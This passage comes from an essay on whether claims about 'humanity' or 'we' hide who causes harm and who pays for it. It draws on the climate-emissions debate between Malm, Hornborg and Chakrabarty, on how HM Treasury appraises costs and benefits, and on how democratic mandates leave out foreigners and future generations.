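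In his essay on the perspective of humanity, Ord writes that because the greatest risks come from our own action, "we can pull back from the brink if we choose". For nuclear weapons, that choice belongs mainly to the leaders of nine states. A nurse in Peru shares the danger but has almost no influence over it. Similarly, The New York Review of Books reports that we spend less than a hundredth as much on preventing our technological self-destruction as on ice cream. The comparison usefully shows that more protection would be affordable, but nobody weighed one against the other when billions of people bought ice cream and a few governments and donors set small budgets for protection.

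### Who "humanity" leaves out

In *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), the human ecology scholars Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg criticised writers who use the term "Anthropocene" (the age in which humans dominate the Earth's natural systems) to blame climate change on the human species. They argued that a small number of British owners, not humanity as a whole, chose to install steam engines because it was profitable, and that neither their workers nor the slaves who grew their cotton had a say.

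Malm and Hornborg also reported that by 2008 the rich countries, with 18.8 per cent of the world's people, had produced 72.7 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty had written that this crisis, unlike earlier ones, offered no lifeboats for the rich. Malm and Hornborg replied that there would be lifeboats for the rich as long as there were human societies on Earth, and pointed to how differently Hurricane Katrina had affected black and white neighbourhoods in New Orleans. They argued that if only some members of a species have a property, the species can't explain it.

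Chakrabarty answered part of this well. He asked his critics to imagine a world with the same number of people and the same reliance on fossil fuels, but in which everyone was prosperous. That world would be fairer, but it would have emitted more and its climate would be worse. Inequality explains who emitted and who is in danger, but warming depends on total emissions. Purdey (2021) makes a similar point in *Anthropos and Human Agency*, warning that an emphasis on diversity can hide the whole.

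But the total doesn't support Purdey's further claim that humanity has overrun the planet partly "because we want to", since few families were trying to increase the human population.

Malm and Hornborg had in mind claims such as "Humanity has caused climate change, and we must all make sacrifices to save ourselves." With the gainers and losers named, this claim might read as follows. People and companies in the rich countries produced most of the carbon dioxide emitted up to 2008, and much of their wealth came from the activities that emitted it. Farmers in the Sahel and families on the coast of Bangladesh, who emitted very little, are among those with most to lose. The rich countries and newer large emitters such as China should therefore cut their emissions. Coal miners will lose their jobs as a result, and the owners of oil fields will lose some of their wealth, while many of the people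 who benefit most are poor or not yet born.

Much of the original claim is true. Carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so warming will continue until worldwide emissions fall close to zero. China now produces roughly a third of those emissions each year, so it has to take part however little it emitted before 1950. Nearly everyone would also be worse off in a world that warmed without limit. But the claim is wrong to treat the people who caused the harm, the people who must pay and the people who will benefit as the same group.

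That changes the kind of argument we need. "We must make sacrifices to save ourselves" appeals to self-interest, like advice to a smoker. In the longer version, a Polish miner would give up his job largely for the sake of other people, so the argument has to appeal to fairness or to concern for them. It also raises the question of who should compensate him, which a politician can avoid by saying "we".

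Naming groups doesn't solve the problem, because "the rich countries" is also a collective. It includes a pensioner in Glasgow who can't afford to heat her flat and excludes a steel magnate in Mumbai. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated in 2022 that the richest tenth of the world's people caused 48 per cent of emissions in 2019 and the poorest half caused 12 per cent. He also estimated that most of the inequality in emissions was by then within countries. How we should divide people depends on the decision. Countries are the right units for a treaty, because governments sign treaties. For a tax on flights, it makes more sense to compare people who fly often with people who don't.

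### The case for adding up anyway

A government can't consider in detail how a policy affects each person. If the Treasury has forty proposals for roads and clinics and enough money for ten, somebody has to summarise what each would achieve. Someone who refuses to add anything up will still choose ten, and the choice will imply that some people's gains were worth more than other people's losses, but nobody will be able to say how much more.

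An explicit sum lets people argue about how much each person's interests should count. If an official writes down a weight of 1 for the lawyer and 5 for the cleaner, the lawyer can object to the 5, which she couldn't do if a minister had only a feeling about whose interests matter more. An unweighted total gives each of them a weight of 1, and critics can demand a defence of that too.

A decision maker may not need to know the right weights. HM Treasury asks officials to calculate "switching values", which are the values of an assumption at which an option stops being worth the money. In the case of the lawyer and the cleaner, the switching value is about 1.67. The policy fails if a dollar is worth more than 1.67 times as much to the cleaner as to the lawyer. A minister who can't say whether the right number is 3 or 9 can still be confident that it is above 1.67. If the cleaner stood to lose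 only $150, the switching value would be 6.67, and the decision would depend on a judgement the minister isn't sure about.

The Treasury also limits how officials can use a total. They must not reject a project merely because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold, and they must consider risks, who gains and loses, and effects without a money value. The total is then evidence for a decision that somebody else makes and answers for. Ministers may still treat it as the decision, because a number is easier to defend in public than a judgement.

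A vote can justify "we" in a different way. In the British referendum of 2016, 51.9 per cent of voters chose to leave the European Union. Although "we want to leave" was false of nearly half the voters, "we have decided to leave" was a reasonable description of what followed, because Parliament had set up the vote, both sides took part in it, and the government then acted for the whole country. People can be bound by a decision they voted against if they had a fair chance to influence it, and a prime minister can announce that decision without claiming that they agreed with it.

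A mandate of this kind covers only people who could take part. It leaves out farmers in the Sahel, who can't vote in American elections, and people born in 2100, who can't yet vote anywhere. To help future people, Wales passed a law in 2015 that created a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can argue for future people's interests without claiming to know their wishes, as a guardian does for a small child.

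An elected government may have the authority to base its climate policy only on harm to its own citizens. If it says "we have decided to count only ourselves", its voters can hold it to account for that decision. But its election is no evidence for a claim that the policy is best for everyone, because most of those people had no vote.
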